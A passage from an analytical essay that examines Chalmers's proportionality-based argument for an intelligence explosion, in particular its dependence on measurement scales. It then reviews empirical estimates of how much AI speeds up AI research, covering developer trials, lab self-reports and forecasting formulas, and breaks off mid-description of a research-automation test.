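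Other properties can also replace intelligence in the argument. Some commentators on the 2010 paper objected that intelligence involves more than processing information, and one of them feared that AI would lack understanding. Chalmers replied that the argument still works if intelligence is understanding, because systems with greater understanding could create systems that understand even more.

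### Strict and loose tracking

The formal version begins by defining a parameter as a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. A parameter G measures a capacity if, for any two systems a and b, G(a) is greater than G(b) exactly when a has more of the capacity. This requires only that the numbers put systems in the right order. Chalmers notes that one might also want degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense", but he makes this optional.

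One parameter can track another strictly or loosely. G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

For example, a system with twice the programming ability of another must have at least twice its reasoning ability.

G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which all systems exceed that level of H. This allows H to rise much more slowly than G, or even to fall for a while as G rises. Suppose that H equals G^(2/3). G does not strictly track H, because an eightfold increase in G brings only a fourfold increase in H. But G does loosely track H, because a high enough G guarantees any given level of H. For example, any system with G above 1,000 has H above 100.

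Chalmers adds that loose tracking must hold "nonvacuously", meaning there must be systems above the required level of G. Without this condition, a limit on G would make loose tracking trivially true. If no system could have G above 1,000, it would be true that every system above 1,000 had an H as high as you like, because there would be no such systems.

### Self-amplifying parameters

For any parameter G, let G′(s) be the highest level of G that a system s can build into another system. If G is programming ability, and a programmer at level 100 can write a program that programs at level 120 but no higher, that programmer has a G of 100 and a G′ of 120.

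G is self-amplifying relative to a system s if it meets two conditions:

- G′(s) is greater than G(s), so s can build something with more G than it has itself.
- G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from s.

A system is downstream from s if a chain of designers leads from s to it, with G rising at every step. s itself has to count as part of its own chain, because the proof compares the first machine with the humans who built it.

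The strict tracking condition is the ratio version of the proportionality thesis, with G in place of intelligence. Because G′ belongs to an individual system, two designers with the same G can have different values of G′, but strict tracking allows little such variation. Suppose two designers are at level 100, and one can build a system at 120 while the other can build one at 150. Any designer at level 101 in the same chain of systems has 1% more G than both, so it must be able to build a system at 151.5 or above.

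### The proof

The argument's two premises are that G is self-amplifying relative to us and that G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose levels of G and H far exceed human levels. He calls these G++ and H++ systems.

Let AI₀ stand for us. Since G is self-amplifying relative to us, we can build a machine, AI₁, with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. AI₁ has δ times as much G as we do, so by strict tracking

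G′(AI₁) ≥ δ·G′(AI₀).

We were able to build AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). Combining the two facts gives

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ·G(AI₁).

AI₁ can therefore build a machine, AI₂, with at least δ times as much G as AI₁ has. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, which can build an AI₃ with at least δ times as much G as its own, and so on. If each machine builds the next, then after n generations

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ·G(AI₀).

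Since δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually exceeds any number. For any given level of H, some level of G guarantees it, so H eventually exceeds any number too.

Suppose humans have a programming ability of 100 and build a machine at 120, so δ is 1.2. The machine is 20% better than its designers, so the best system it can build must be at least 20% better than the best they can build. They have already built one at 120, so the machine can build one at 144 or above. A machine at 144 can build one at 172.8 or above. The table continues the calculation in multiples of the human level. Its last column shows a reasoning ability that rises as G^(2/3).

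| Generation | Programming ability (G), at least | Reasoning ability (H), at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (humans) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 38 | 11 |
| 25 | 95 | 21 |
| 26 | 114 | 24 |
| 38 | 1,021 | 101 |

Programming ability passes a hundred times the human level in the 26th generation. Reasoning ability reaches that level in the 38th, because a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. Chalmers uses the same two targets as an illustration, giving log_δ 100 generations for G and log_δ 1000 for H.

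These figures are the slowest progress the premises allow if every machine builds at least what the proof guarantees it can. Suppose humans could have built a machine at 150 but stopped at 120. By strict tracking, the machine at 120 can build one at least 1.5 times its own level, or 180. If every later machine built the best system it could, G would reach a hundred times the human level within 12 generations.

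The proof is about growth per generation and does not specify how long each generation takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if the generation time is fixed, growth cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large the improvements are. For growth to do so, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. In an example from Chalmers, each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and twice as fast, so the generation time keeps halving, as it does in a speed explosion.

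### How much weaker the assumptions can be

The premises as stated cover every system in every chain that starts with us. Chalmers shows that the argument can manage with much less.

The tracking relations need only hold within one type of system, such as a family of AI architectures. Systems of that type must be able to build better systems of the same type, and we must be able to build the first one. Suppose programming ability and reasoning go together in one kind of neural network but not in machines of other designs. Designers could then get an explosion of both by keeping to that kind of network. Finding machines in which the correlations fail would therefore not refute the argument.

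The tracking relations also need to last only long enough to reach the target. With a first factor of 1.2, returns could diminish, or improvement could stop, after the 26th generation for G or the 38th for H. In his version about intelligence, Chalmers also lets the thesis hold for only one size of increase. For G, this would mean that a designer 20% better than another can build systems at least 20% better, while a designer 1% better might build systems that are no better.

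The argument also works if two capacities amplify each other, even if neither is self-amplifying on its own. Chalmers calls such capacities jointly self-amplifying. Suppose building better AI takes both programming ability and skill at choosing experiments, and a designer can raise both abilities in its successor to 1.2 times the lower of its own two levels. A designer with 100 in both can build a machine with 120 in both, which can build one with 144 in both. But a designer with 200 in programming and 100 in choosing experiments can still build only a machine with 120 in both, so its extra programming ability doesn't improve its successor.

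The last change lets G loosely track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, instead of H itself. Chalmers uses happiness as an example. He does not find it especially plausible that better designers are happier, but he finds it somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. If the designers choose to use this capacity, happiness could explode along with design ability. The happy systems could be the next designers in the main line or offshoots that never design anything.

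Chalmers makes the same point about other abilities. Skill at design may correlate only weakly with skill at science or diplomacy, but it plausibly correlates more strongly with the ability to build good scientists or diplomats.

In principle, a system far less intelligent overall than a human could start the explosion if it could improve itself or design better systems. Chalmers mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines as a theoretical example, although nobody had implemented one when he wrote. He considers humans the clearest practical case of a system that can start one.

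### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sums up the analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Manifestation means that systems actually use their capacities. Each part of the formula could fail, so there are three kinds of obstacle.

Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or get diminishing returns after the first few machines. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to the limit. He also sees some reason to think people can emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them.

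A series of small improvements could also get stuck at a design that no small change makes better, even though much better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers thinks the enormous number of possible paths makes this less likely. Designers can also notice a promising kind of design very different from the current one and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

If there are correlation obstacles, an explosion of G would have little effect on anything people care about. Machines might become far better programmers without getting any better at solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. Chalmers regards the strength of the correlations as an open question, but suspects that enough capacities will correlate with G to make the explosion interesting.

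Manifestation obstacles are the same as the defeaters in the original argument. Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money. Others are motivational, as when people or machines decide not to build more capable successors, or prevent others from doing so. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

### The case for proportionality

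Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously among the structural obstacles. He replies that small advantages in a designer often seem to produce large advantages in what it designs. He expects a 10% increase in capacities related to intelligence to bring a larger gain in the next generation, because the increase would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs.

For evidence from humans, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He takes their design capacities to differ relatively little, although Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance". If Turing was, say, 50% better at design, his designs would need to be only 50% better than an average person's for proportionality to hold. The actual difference seems much larger, so on this evidence returns to design ability could fall a long way before proportionality failed.

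Chalmers argues that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his 2012 reply, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He suggests that such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, if not as far as we are above mice.

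In the same reply, Chalmers says he was mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

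## Whether self-amplifying capacities avoid the scale problem

Basing the argument on programming ability instead of intelligence avoids having to define intelligence, but it may still require a measure of how much better one programmer is than another. Chalmers warned that rescaling could defeat his original argument. He does not apply that warning to the new argument, whose first premise is that some capacity G is self-amplifying, starting with humans. The second premise is that G loosely tracks H, a capacity people care about, so that enough G guarantees any level of H.

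### Self-amplification with the numbers removed

One part of the first premise, that humans can build something with more G than they have, only requires ranking systems by G. The other part, strict tracking, needs a scale for G just as it did for intelligence, because a designer with 20% more G must be able to build systems with at least 20% more G. If people can rank programmers but cannot agree how far apart they are, "20% better at programming" is no clearer than "20% more intelligent".

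Part of what strict tracking implies holds under every rescaling, namely that a better designer can always build something better than a worse designer's best work. If that is true, and humans can build a machine better than themselves, then the machine can build something better than the humans' best work. Since the machine is itself no better than the humans' best work, it can build something better than itself, and so can each of its successors.

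This is essentially Good's argument, which doesn't specify how much each machine improves on the last. Chalmers used proportionality to settle this, so his argument depends on the multiples.

### Choosing G to make the premise true

Chalmers requires G only to rank systems correctly, so any rescaling that preserves the ranking measures the same capacity equally well. The argument also requires only one suitable G, so a defender can search for a scale on which the premise holds.

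A scale that satisfies strict tracking exactly is usually easy to find. By Abel's equation, one exists if designs always surpass their designers and design ability rises continuously with level. For example, the halving line never passes level 200 on its original scale, but on the scale 100/(200 − x), G doubles in every generation. Programming ability would then count as self-amplifying even though the line levels off on the original scale.

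Chalmers does not discuss this possibility, but a detail of his definition limits it. G must give a number to every cognitive system, and he does not say whether that includes systems that could exist but never will. Suppose it does, and suppose a system at level 250 is possible. G must then give that system a finite number higher than that of any machine in the halving line. But if the premise were true, the machines' G would eventually pass every finite number, so no choice of G can make the premise true of this line. On this reading, the premise implies that the machines eventually overtake every possible system, whichever scale is used.

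Even so, the best possible systems might be only slightly better than humans, which Chalmers counts as a structural obstacle to self-amplification. But if systems could approach a limit of 200 without ever reaching it, G would still double in every generation on the scale 100/(200 − x).

The weaker version of the premise is even easier to satisfy. Chalmers lets self-amplification stop once G has reached a target, such as a hundredfold increase. Suppose G is 100/(200 − x) at level x up to level 199.5, where it equals 200, and rises by one unit for each further level. Every possible system then has a finite G, including one at level 250, which gets 250.5, and the order of systems is unchanged. Each of the first seven machines still has twice its designer's G, and the seventh reaches 128. It has met the hundredfold target, although on the original scale it is at level 199.2 and its designer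 was at 198.4. The target is meaningful only if there is a reason to think that multiples of G are.

### When degrees of G must match degrees of the capacity

Chalmers's optional requirement, that degrees of G correspond to degrees of the capacity, would stop a defender from choosing a scale just because it makes the premise true. If the original levels of the halving line are the real degrees of programming ability, the defender cannot rescale them with 100/(200 − x).

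To apply this requirement, however, someone has to know how much better one programmer is than another, and the same question about intelligence had no agreed answer. Dropping the requirement would remove the need to justify a scale, but it would reduce the premise to little more than the claim that better designers build better systems.

A narrow capacity may be easier to measure on a scale with meaningful multiples. One chess player can be twice as strong as another in Bradley–Terry terms, for instance, and some of what programmers do can be measured in units such as working time. But this helps only where someone has found a suitable scale, and the capacity must also be self-amplifying, which chess strength is not.

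A defender could instead admit that the scale of G is arbitrary and rely on H for what matters. In the halving line, the G that makes the proportionality premise true is just 2 raised to the generation number. The second premise, that enough G guarantees any level of H, then means that enough generations guarantee any level of H. That is very nearly the conclusion, so a defender would need almost as much evidence for the second premise as for the conclusion.

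### Whether "any level of H" has a fixed meaning

Loose tracking depends on a scale for H, even though it compares no multiples or differences. It requires that, for every level of H, enough G guarantees reaching it, and the scale determines which levels there are.

Suppose H is reasoning ability, and that it follows the halving line while G doubles in each generation.

| G | H | H rescaled as 100/(200 − H) |
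|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 |
| 4 | 175 | 4 |
| 8 | 187.5 | 8 |
| 16 | 193.75 | 16 |

Loose tracking fails on the original scale, where no amount of G guarantees an H above 200, but holds on the rescaled version, where enough G guarantees any value of H. Each machine reasons equally well whichever scale is used. As with G, H can be rescaled this way only if no system the scale has to cover is at 200 or above on the original scale.

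Chalmers also explains loose tracking informally, as the requirement that raising G far enough always raises H at least a little. This is weaker than his formal definition if the increases may get smaller. In the table, more G always brings more H, so both scales meet the informal requirement, including the one on which H never passes 200. If every increase must instead be at least some fixed size, H will pass any number, but comparing the sizes of the increases requires an interval scale.

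The second premise therefore requires less of the scale than the first. The spacing of H doesn't matter as long as the scale has no upper bound, so H can be measured directly or by its logarithm, provided the numbers stay positive. But whether to give a scale an upper bound is still a choice, and people can choose differently for the same ability, as with the two measures of reliability.

### The argument restated with landmarks

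Naming landmarks removes this dependence. A landmark could be the proof of a particular theorem, or a cure for all known diseases, which is among the benefits Chalmers hopes for from an intelligence explosion. Suppose one theorem requires a reasoning ability of 190 and another requires 210. The machine at 193.75 is the first to prove the easier theorem, and no machine in the line ever proves the harder one. Rescaling H as in the table puts that machine at 16 and the easier theorem at 10, so the machine still proves it. The harder theorem has no value on the new scale, but it remains beyond every machine in the line.

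The argument's conclusion can then be stated without a scale:

There is a chain of systems, starting with humans, in which each system can build the next and the last one reaches the landmark.

The claim is that at least one path of successive designs has no ceiling below the landmark. It concerns what systems are capable of, so wars, shortages and decisions to stop could still prevent anyone from following that path. The claim is most interesting for landmarks that neither humans nor any machine they could build directly would reach, because easier landmarks don't require machines to design machines.

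The claim doesn't require ranking the systems in the chain. A machine might be better than its designer at programming but worse at choosing experiments, and it would not matter which was better overall, as long as the machine could build the next one.

The restatement also keeps much of the flexibility of Chalmers's argument. It needs only one path, just as he needed only one type of AI system, and his "hill-leaping" can supply part of that path. He also wondered whether some areas of "intelligence space" might be impossible to reach by small steps or leaps, and compared them to inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets never produce them. No path would reach a landmark in such an area, even if the machines improved forever.

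A dispute between Chalmers and Selmer Bringsjord, one of the commentators on the 2010 paper, shows why the landmark must be specified. Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines able to compute things no ordinary computer can, and concluded that AI could not lead to superintelligence. Chalmers doubts that this limit applies to a machine that can manipulate physical processes, and adds that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be within the limit, with plenty of room above Einstein. Bringsjord may have found a ceiling below one landmark, computing something that no ordinary computer can, but that ceiling could be far above another, such as a cure for all known diseases.

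### What is lost without proportionality

The restatement keeps the conclusion people care about but, unlike the proportionality thesis, gives no reason to believe it. If the thesis held, one successful step would guarantee the next, and the steps would add up to any target. Without it, ten successful generations are evidence that an eleventh will succeed, but they don't guarantee it or show how many more are needed to reach the landmark. Someone who believes the chain exists has to argue for it from what is known about the landmark and the systems that might reach it.

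The restatement also leaves out pace. Robin Hanson, an economist and another of the commentators, had called the conclusion of the original argument too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replies that this ignores how long it would take. At three IQ points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which he counts as greater-than-human intelligence but not superintelligence. He says culture is perhaps more powerful, but sees little reason to expect it to produce a gain as large as the one from mouse to human within centuries. Hanson had pointed out that the last 100,000 years brought an increase of about that size. Since the restatement sets no deadline, a chain that took another 100,000 years would satisfy it, though few people would call that an explosion.

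*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that, in a model where machines improve in distinct generations, a measure of capability rises to infinity by some finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Suppose the first generation of the halving line takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is two years on any scale of ability. On the original scale, the gains add up to only 100, so the machines approach 200, but on the scale 100/(200 − x) the gains have no limit, so the same machines rise to infinity in two years.

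The date of a landmark, by contrast, is the same on every scale. The restatement can therefore include a deadline without a scale of intelligence, but the deadline needs evidence about how long each generation takes.

### Turing and the other evidence for proportionality

Thorstad's objections to the comparison between Turing and an average person also apply to the new argument. He accepts that proportionality may have held at some point in the history of AI, but denies that it will continue through many generations of machines.

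The new argument permits capacities other than intelligence, so Thorstad considers replacing intelligence with design ability throughout the example. He concludes that the example then "fails on both ends". He doubts that the two people's design abilities differed only a little, and it is not obvious that the systems Turing designed could design anything.

The point about Turing's systems is especially damaging if G is the ability to design. Strict tracking compares the best designers that two people can build, so a computer that designs nothing is no evidence about them. The example supports the premise's claim about order, since the better designer built the better machine, but it gives no information about the ratio.

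Part of Thorstad's wider case against an intelligence explosion is about the pace of research. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each catch takes longer than the last. For example, the United States approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Rescaling intelligence can't remove this decline, because it is measured in drugs and dollars. However, the figures show only that discoveries have become more expensive, not that any drug is impossible to find. A similar decline in machine design would be a reason to expect advances to come later, but not necessarily to expect a ceiling.

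His arguments about bottlenecks and physics come closer to establishing a ceiling. If designers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm as much as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so they cannot keep shrinking for long. A critic using such a limit against the restatement would have to show that every path to the landmark runs into it. The first limit, for instance, would not apply to an algorithm that avoids the slow part.

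### Measures made by humans

Dennett worries that human measures of intelligence are too centred on humans. Chalmers replies that they at least capture something humans care about. He adds that the argument may also work on a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise, and that Dennett gives no reason to reject any of the premises.

The reply is more convincing for landmarks than for scales. A human-centred scale could exaggerate the distances between abilities that matter to humans, and so create or hide proportionality. A landmark such as a cure for all known diseases is just as human-centred, but whether a machine has reached it does not depend on distances along a scale. If people care about such a cure, that is reason enough to ask whether machines could find one.

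One weakness of landmarks is that people can only name achievements they can conceive of. A mouse could not have named proving a theorem, and humans may likewise be unable to name most of what would distinguish a superintelligence from a machine slightly better than themselves. They can partly avoid this by naming a familiar achievement and requiring that it be done much faster, as Chalmers does when he imagines a being that repeats the Manhattan Project in a second. But such a landmark tests speed, which his argument treats as separate from intelligence.

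### Two parodies as tests

A teacher at Berkeley put to Chalmers a "teaching explosion" argument that copies Good's almost word for word, replacing Good's machine with a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Chalmers questions whether proportionality holds for teachers and doubts that we know how to teach a superteacher. He also thinks the limits of the human brain may lead to diminishing returns for extraordinary teachers.

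The teaching parody tests how to read the premise about self-amplification. Each generation of teachers could be slightly better than the last while their ability approaches a limit set by the brain. If G can be any scale that keeps teachers in order, teaching ability can still be self-amplifying, and the parody satisfies the premise. A premise that is true both here and in an explosion is too weak. The restatement does better. If the landmark is teaching an average ten-year-old all of university mathematics in a week, the brain's capacity to learn probably puts a ceiling below it, however many generations of teachers try. Unlike a teacher, an AI designer can give the next system a different kind of brain. That removes this ceiling, but another may still lie below the landmark.

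Hanson wrote a harsher parody in 2011, the "betterness explosion". In it, someone discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, more attractive and better organised. They then improve the theory, become better still, and soon rule the world. Hanson thinks that "intelligence", as people use the word, mostly means mental betterness. It covers many useful abilities, and theories that improve a wide range of abilities at once are rare. He makes an exception for removing a handicap, as when a drug that clouds the mind wears off and many abilities improve together.

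Betterness fails Chalmers's definitions even before a scale is chosen. A capacity must be comparable between any two systems, and there is no fact about whether better jokes outweigh better health. Replacing intelligence with a narrower capacity helps most with this problem of comparison. If Hanson is right that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, there may be no single way to rank systems by it, while programming ability comes closer to allowing one. Even programming is partly a bundle, since one system may write faster code and another may make fewer mistakes.

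Hanson's doubt can also be raised against the restatement, because a landmark such as curing all known diseases requires many abilities. If each has to be improved separately, the chain may be very long. But the landmark could still be reached unless the ceiling on at least one necessary ability was too low. A theory of everything mental would shorten the chain, so its absence is a better argument against a sudden explosion than against a slow one.

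### Replies that weaken the claim

Some defenders have answered recent critics by defending a weaker claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. According to the paper, the weak version has considerably better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

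Weaker claims also depend less on a scale of intelligence. A prediction that machines will gain some dangerous ability within a few years of automating AI research has to specify the ability and the time frame, but it doesn't have to assume a hundredfold increase in any quantity.

The paper also defends strong growth, and a discussion under the post shows one way to measure growth in meaningful multiples. The default assumption is that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. A reader objects that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time does not make its results twice as good, since accuracy rises only linearly as compute rises exponentially. The post's author replies that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. If a laboratory could copy its best engineer, Ava, the copies might well contribute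 more than the same number of new employees, whose average ability would fall as the laboratory hired more.

The amount of research labour has a true zero, and two hundred copies of Ava are twice as many as one hundred, so this candidate for G avoids the arbitrary choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that models based on research labour describe a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. It treats them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

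The remaining difficulty is the link from G to H. The reader grants that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but expects a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all of Ava's blind spots. If a landmark requires an idea that Ava would never have, a million copies may get no closer to it than one would.

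## Measuring design ability in its own units

We can measure a designer by the time, compute or money its work saves, without rating its intelligence. All three have true zeros, so it is meaningful to say that one designer saves twice as much as another. This approach is more direct than counting copies of an engineer, which shows how much labour a company has but not what that labour achieves. In October 2024, for example, a new training method called Muon cut the record time for training a small language model to a fixed standard from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, making training 1.26 times as fast.

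### Speed-up factors and compute-equivalent gain

The research speed-up factor is the rate of progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. With a factor of 2, a team does a year's research in six months. Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise performance as much as a single improvement does. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to techniques such as giving a finished model access to tools. Most matched the effect of a more than fivefold increase in training compute.

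Like effective compute, compute-equivalent gain depends on the task and on the models used for comparison. It also leaves out the effort needed to find the improvement. A fivefold gain counts the same whether a laboratory finds it in a week or in three years. The speed-up factor does count time, but not whether the research is worth doing, so a team that reaches a dead end twice as fast still has a speed-up factor of two.

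The speed-up factor also has two reasonable zero points: 0, where the team makes no progress, and 1, where the AI gives no help. If the factor rises from 1.1 to 1.2, the team gets only 9% faster, but the AI's contribution doubles from an extra 10% to an extra 20%. Anyone testing whether AI designers are improving proportionately has to choose between measuring the team's speed and measuring the AI's contribution.

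### Trials and self-reports

In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 of their own tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

A second trial, in late 2025, suggested that newer tools do save time. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. But METR (2026) found that developers were withholding from the trial the tasks for which they most wanted AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Such a trial can measure only work that people are willing to do without AI, so it probably underestimates the benefit, and the underestimate grows as the tools improve.

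Self-reports from Anthropic researchers are much higher. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their median estimate of their productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the normal level. With the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the average estimate was four times the normal level. Todd doubts the gains are this large, partly because METR's developers had misjudged their own speed so badly.

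"Four times as productive" is also ambiguous. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt distinguishes several possible meanings. It could mean a fourfold serial acceleration, where AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. It could mean a fourfold parallel acceleration, where AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees, which is a much smaller gain. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even if employees would not have done half of it otherwise. Greenblatt guessed that the serial acceleration from Mythos was about 1.55 times.

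Output is easier to count. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates the gain with a standard economic formula:

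research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β).

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was half, and AI helps with nothing else, writing eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. But developers in METR's first trial wrote longer code when they used AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same work, its real output has grown only 4.4-fold, and the estimated gain falls to about 2. Kwa's best guess is 2.5.

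### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers who work four times as fast do not make AI progress four times as fast, because they still need computers for their experiments. Redwood Research suggests that the pace of software progress is roughly

(serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45.

With no extra compute, a fourfold labour acceleration makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour acceleration of about 5.3. The required acceleration would be 3.7 if the exponent on labour were 0.7, and about 21 if it were 0.3, both of which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible. The AI Futures Project's model implies a required acceleration of about 8.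 Anthropic's statement implies about 40, if its survey of employees measured serial acceleration.

The most detailed look inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

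METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. So its estimate of research speed comes from a capability index whose spacing is disputed. A scale that put the top scores closer together would shrink the estimate, as it would shrink the 2024 acceleration on Epoch AI's own index.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) avoids this dependence on an index. It defines a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing by at least as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Squaring every value of effective compute would square both factors and leave the comparison unchanged.

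Small differences matter here because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

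Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which would require software progress to be two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have accelerated by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the pace for months requires a larger acceleration in labour, perhaps tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff were informally reporting by then, but the agreement is weak support for either figure, since the twelvefold gain is self-reported and the tenfold estimate rests on several rough assumptions.

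Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more computers for experiments. Taking this into account reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If labour and experiment compute both grow 2.5-fold, software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast by Redwood Research's formula. Labour alone would have made it 1.66 times as fast, which is 44% of the increase. Compute alone would have provided 34%, and the remaining 22% exists only because both grew. AI's share therefore depends partly on how one divides this joint gain.

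### Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort

To forecast a feedback loop, one has to know how much research each further improvement takes. Forecasters often use the formula

S = c·R^r.

Here S is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of computers can do. R is the total research effort so far, and c is a constant. The exponent r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2.

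This claim passes Suppes's test because counting effort in hours instead of years, or changing the unit of efficiency, changes c but not r. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers at work, and r determines whether progress speeds up.

| r | Growth in cumulative effort needed to double efficiency | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
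|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times as long |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times as long |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. But if labour has an exponent of only 0.55, as in Redwood Research's formula, and experiments do not get cheaper, r has to be above about 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

These thresholds hold only if both sides of the loop use the same measure of efficiency. Forecasters usually estimate efficiency from training compute, which requires a reference family of models. With Ho and colleagues' slopes, raising a gain measured against LLaMA 2 to the power of 1.67 gives the gain measured against LLaMA 3.1. An r of 0.8 then becomes 1.33, so the same history seems to imply a slowdown with one reference family and an explosion with the other.

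Counting how many AI researchers the computers can run resolves the contradiction. If that number doubles whenever efficiency doubles on the LLaMA 2 measure, it less than doubles when efficiency doubles on the LLaMA 3.1 measure. The threshold for acceleration on the second measure is therefore 1.67, and r, at 1.33, is still below it. So comparing r with the threshold gives a meaningful claim about ratios, but r alone does not.

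### How many ordinary researchers is a smarter one worth?

The formula works best when better software only means more copies of the same researcher. But better software also produces better researchers, and using the formula then requires estimating how many ordinary researchers each of them is worth. This is hard even when the better researcher is only faster. Cotra stresses that ten researchers do not do ten times as much valuable work as one, so a researcher who thinks ten times as fast is worth more than ten people. If a team's output grew with the square root of its size, that researcher would be worth a hundred people.

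Quality is even harder to measure. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, published in December 2025, includes "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. The model measures taste by the spread of ability among human researchers, then converts it into how much more a researcher learns from the same experiments. This is sensible because a laboratory with limited computers gains a lot from using them well, but the conversion brings back the problem of spacing.

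Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average gets 1.5 times as much from each experiment as an average researcher. If every further standard deviation multiplies the value by 1.5, a system six standard deviations above average gets 11.4 times as much. If each one instead adds half the average researcher's value, the system gets only 4 times as much. At two standard deviations, the rules give 2.25 and 2, and there are plenty of people to check them against. There is nobody to check them against at six, and the forecast depends on which rule continues to hold.

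The conversion fails altogether if a discovery takes an idea that no number of ordinary researchers would have.

### Asking AI to make the discovery

Epoch AI tested research ability more directly by asking models to match a human discovery they had not seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

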